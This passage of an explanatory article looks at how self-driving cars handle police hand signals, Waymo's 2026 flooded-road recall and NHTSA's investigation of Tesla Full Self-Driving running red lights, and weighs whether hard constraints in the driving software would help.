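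Moving off while an officer is holding traffic is a forbidden action, and a car that recognises the signal could easily treat it as a hard constraint. But the signal is harder to recognise than a school bus's stop arm, which has a standard shape and colour. An officer may raise a palm, point, or wave one lane through while holding another.

Hand signals also show how a fixed rule can be too simple. Hogan observes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions* that police sometimes need drivers to ignore the normal rules and follow instructions. A car with an absolute ban on passing a red light would stay stopped even when an officer waved it through. The ban needs an exception for officers, but a car with that exception could run the light if it mistook a pedestrian's wave for an officer's.

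### Slowing for a flood

Waymo's description of the flooded-road recall of May 2026 indicates that the software noticed the water and the danger but responded too weakly, rather than misreading the scene. On faster roads, a car "may slow but not stop in response to detecting a potentially untraversable flooded lane", according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

Slowing down is a reasonable first response to uncertainty. Tas's planner does this too, but it keeps a full emergency stop available. Waymo's car could slow down and then still drive into standing water, where it might lose control, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026).

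A hard constraint against entering any lane that the software has marked as potentially untraversable would have prevented this. How much risk the rule would add depends on how often the software marks a lane that is only wet. If 99 of every 100 marked lanes had only shallow puddles, the car would make 99 needless stops on fast roads for each flood it avoided, and each stop would carry some risk of a rear-end crash. Waymo hasn't published that proportion. The rule would add much less risk if the car slowed early, scanned the lane again, and then stopped unless it had good evidence that the water was shallow.

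In the meantime, Waymo again restricted where its cars could go. By 20 April it had tightened the weather limits on its service and updated the maps in all 3,791 affected vehicles. A permanent remedy was still under development when NHTSA acknowledged the recall in May.

### Tesla and the red lights

NHTSA's investigation of Tesla is much larger, and the cause of the violations is less clear. It covers an estimated 2.88 million vehicles with Full Self-Driving, the supervised system that once rolled through stop signs. The agency opened it in October 2025 after reports that the system had driven through red lights or against the direction of traffic. At that point NHTSA listed 58 incidents, with 14 crashes or fires, 23 injuries and no deaths.

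By 3 December, NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports that it requires companies to file, and 4 media reports (*Information Request ID PE25012-01*, 2025). Some of these 80 reports may describe the same incident, because a driver may complain about a crash that Tesla also reported. NHTSA says the reports "may relate to the alleged defect", so some may have another explanation.

These numbers also can't be compared with Waymo's or Zoox's. The robotaxi companies own their fleets and can search their own recordings, while NHTSA counts a Tesla that runs a red light only if it crashes or somebody complains. But Tesla's fleet is hundreds of times larger, so even a very low rate of violations would produce many reports.

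Some of the early reports came from a single junction in Joppa, Maryland, and Tesla told the agency it had taken action there, according to EVMagz. The cluster suggests a local cause, such as an odd layout that makes the software follow the wrong signal. If the planner ran red lights to save time, the reports would probably be more spread out. But a local cause would explain only some of the reports, and Tesla hasn't said publicly what it changed.

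The investigation began as a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of NHTSA's process. In January 2026 Tesla asked for more time, partly because it still had 8,313 records to review by hand, and the agency extended the deadline for two of its questions to 23 February (NHTSA, 2026). Two other NHTSA matters involving Tesla are easy to confuse with this one. The first is an investigation of how the system performs in poor visibility, which has moved past the preliminary stage. *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla's 'full self-driving' mode* (E&E News) reports that it covers more than 3 million vehicles and nine incidents, one of them fatal. *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026) describes the second, a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis, a fleet of about 1,000 vehicles, speed in active school zones.

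In its letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for information that would settle whether a hard constraint could have helped. For each crash, Tesla must provide a timeline that starts 30 seconds before the first violation and includes how the software classified the signals and lane markings, whether it was right, whether its reading conflicted with the map, and what it planned to do. A hard constraint would have kept the car at the line if the software read the light as red and planned to drive through anyway, but not if it read the light as green. If its reading conflicted with the map, a rule requiring the two to agree might have stopped the car.

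Drivers of these cars are also supposed to override the system when necessary. NHTSA therefore asks what warning the system gives before it does something that may be illegal, how far ahead the warning comes, and whether an attentive driver could step in. A driver who sees the car slow down normally for a red light has little reason to keep a foot over the brake. If the car then starts into the junction, the driver may have only a second or two to notice and stop it.
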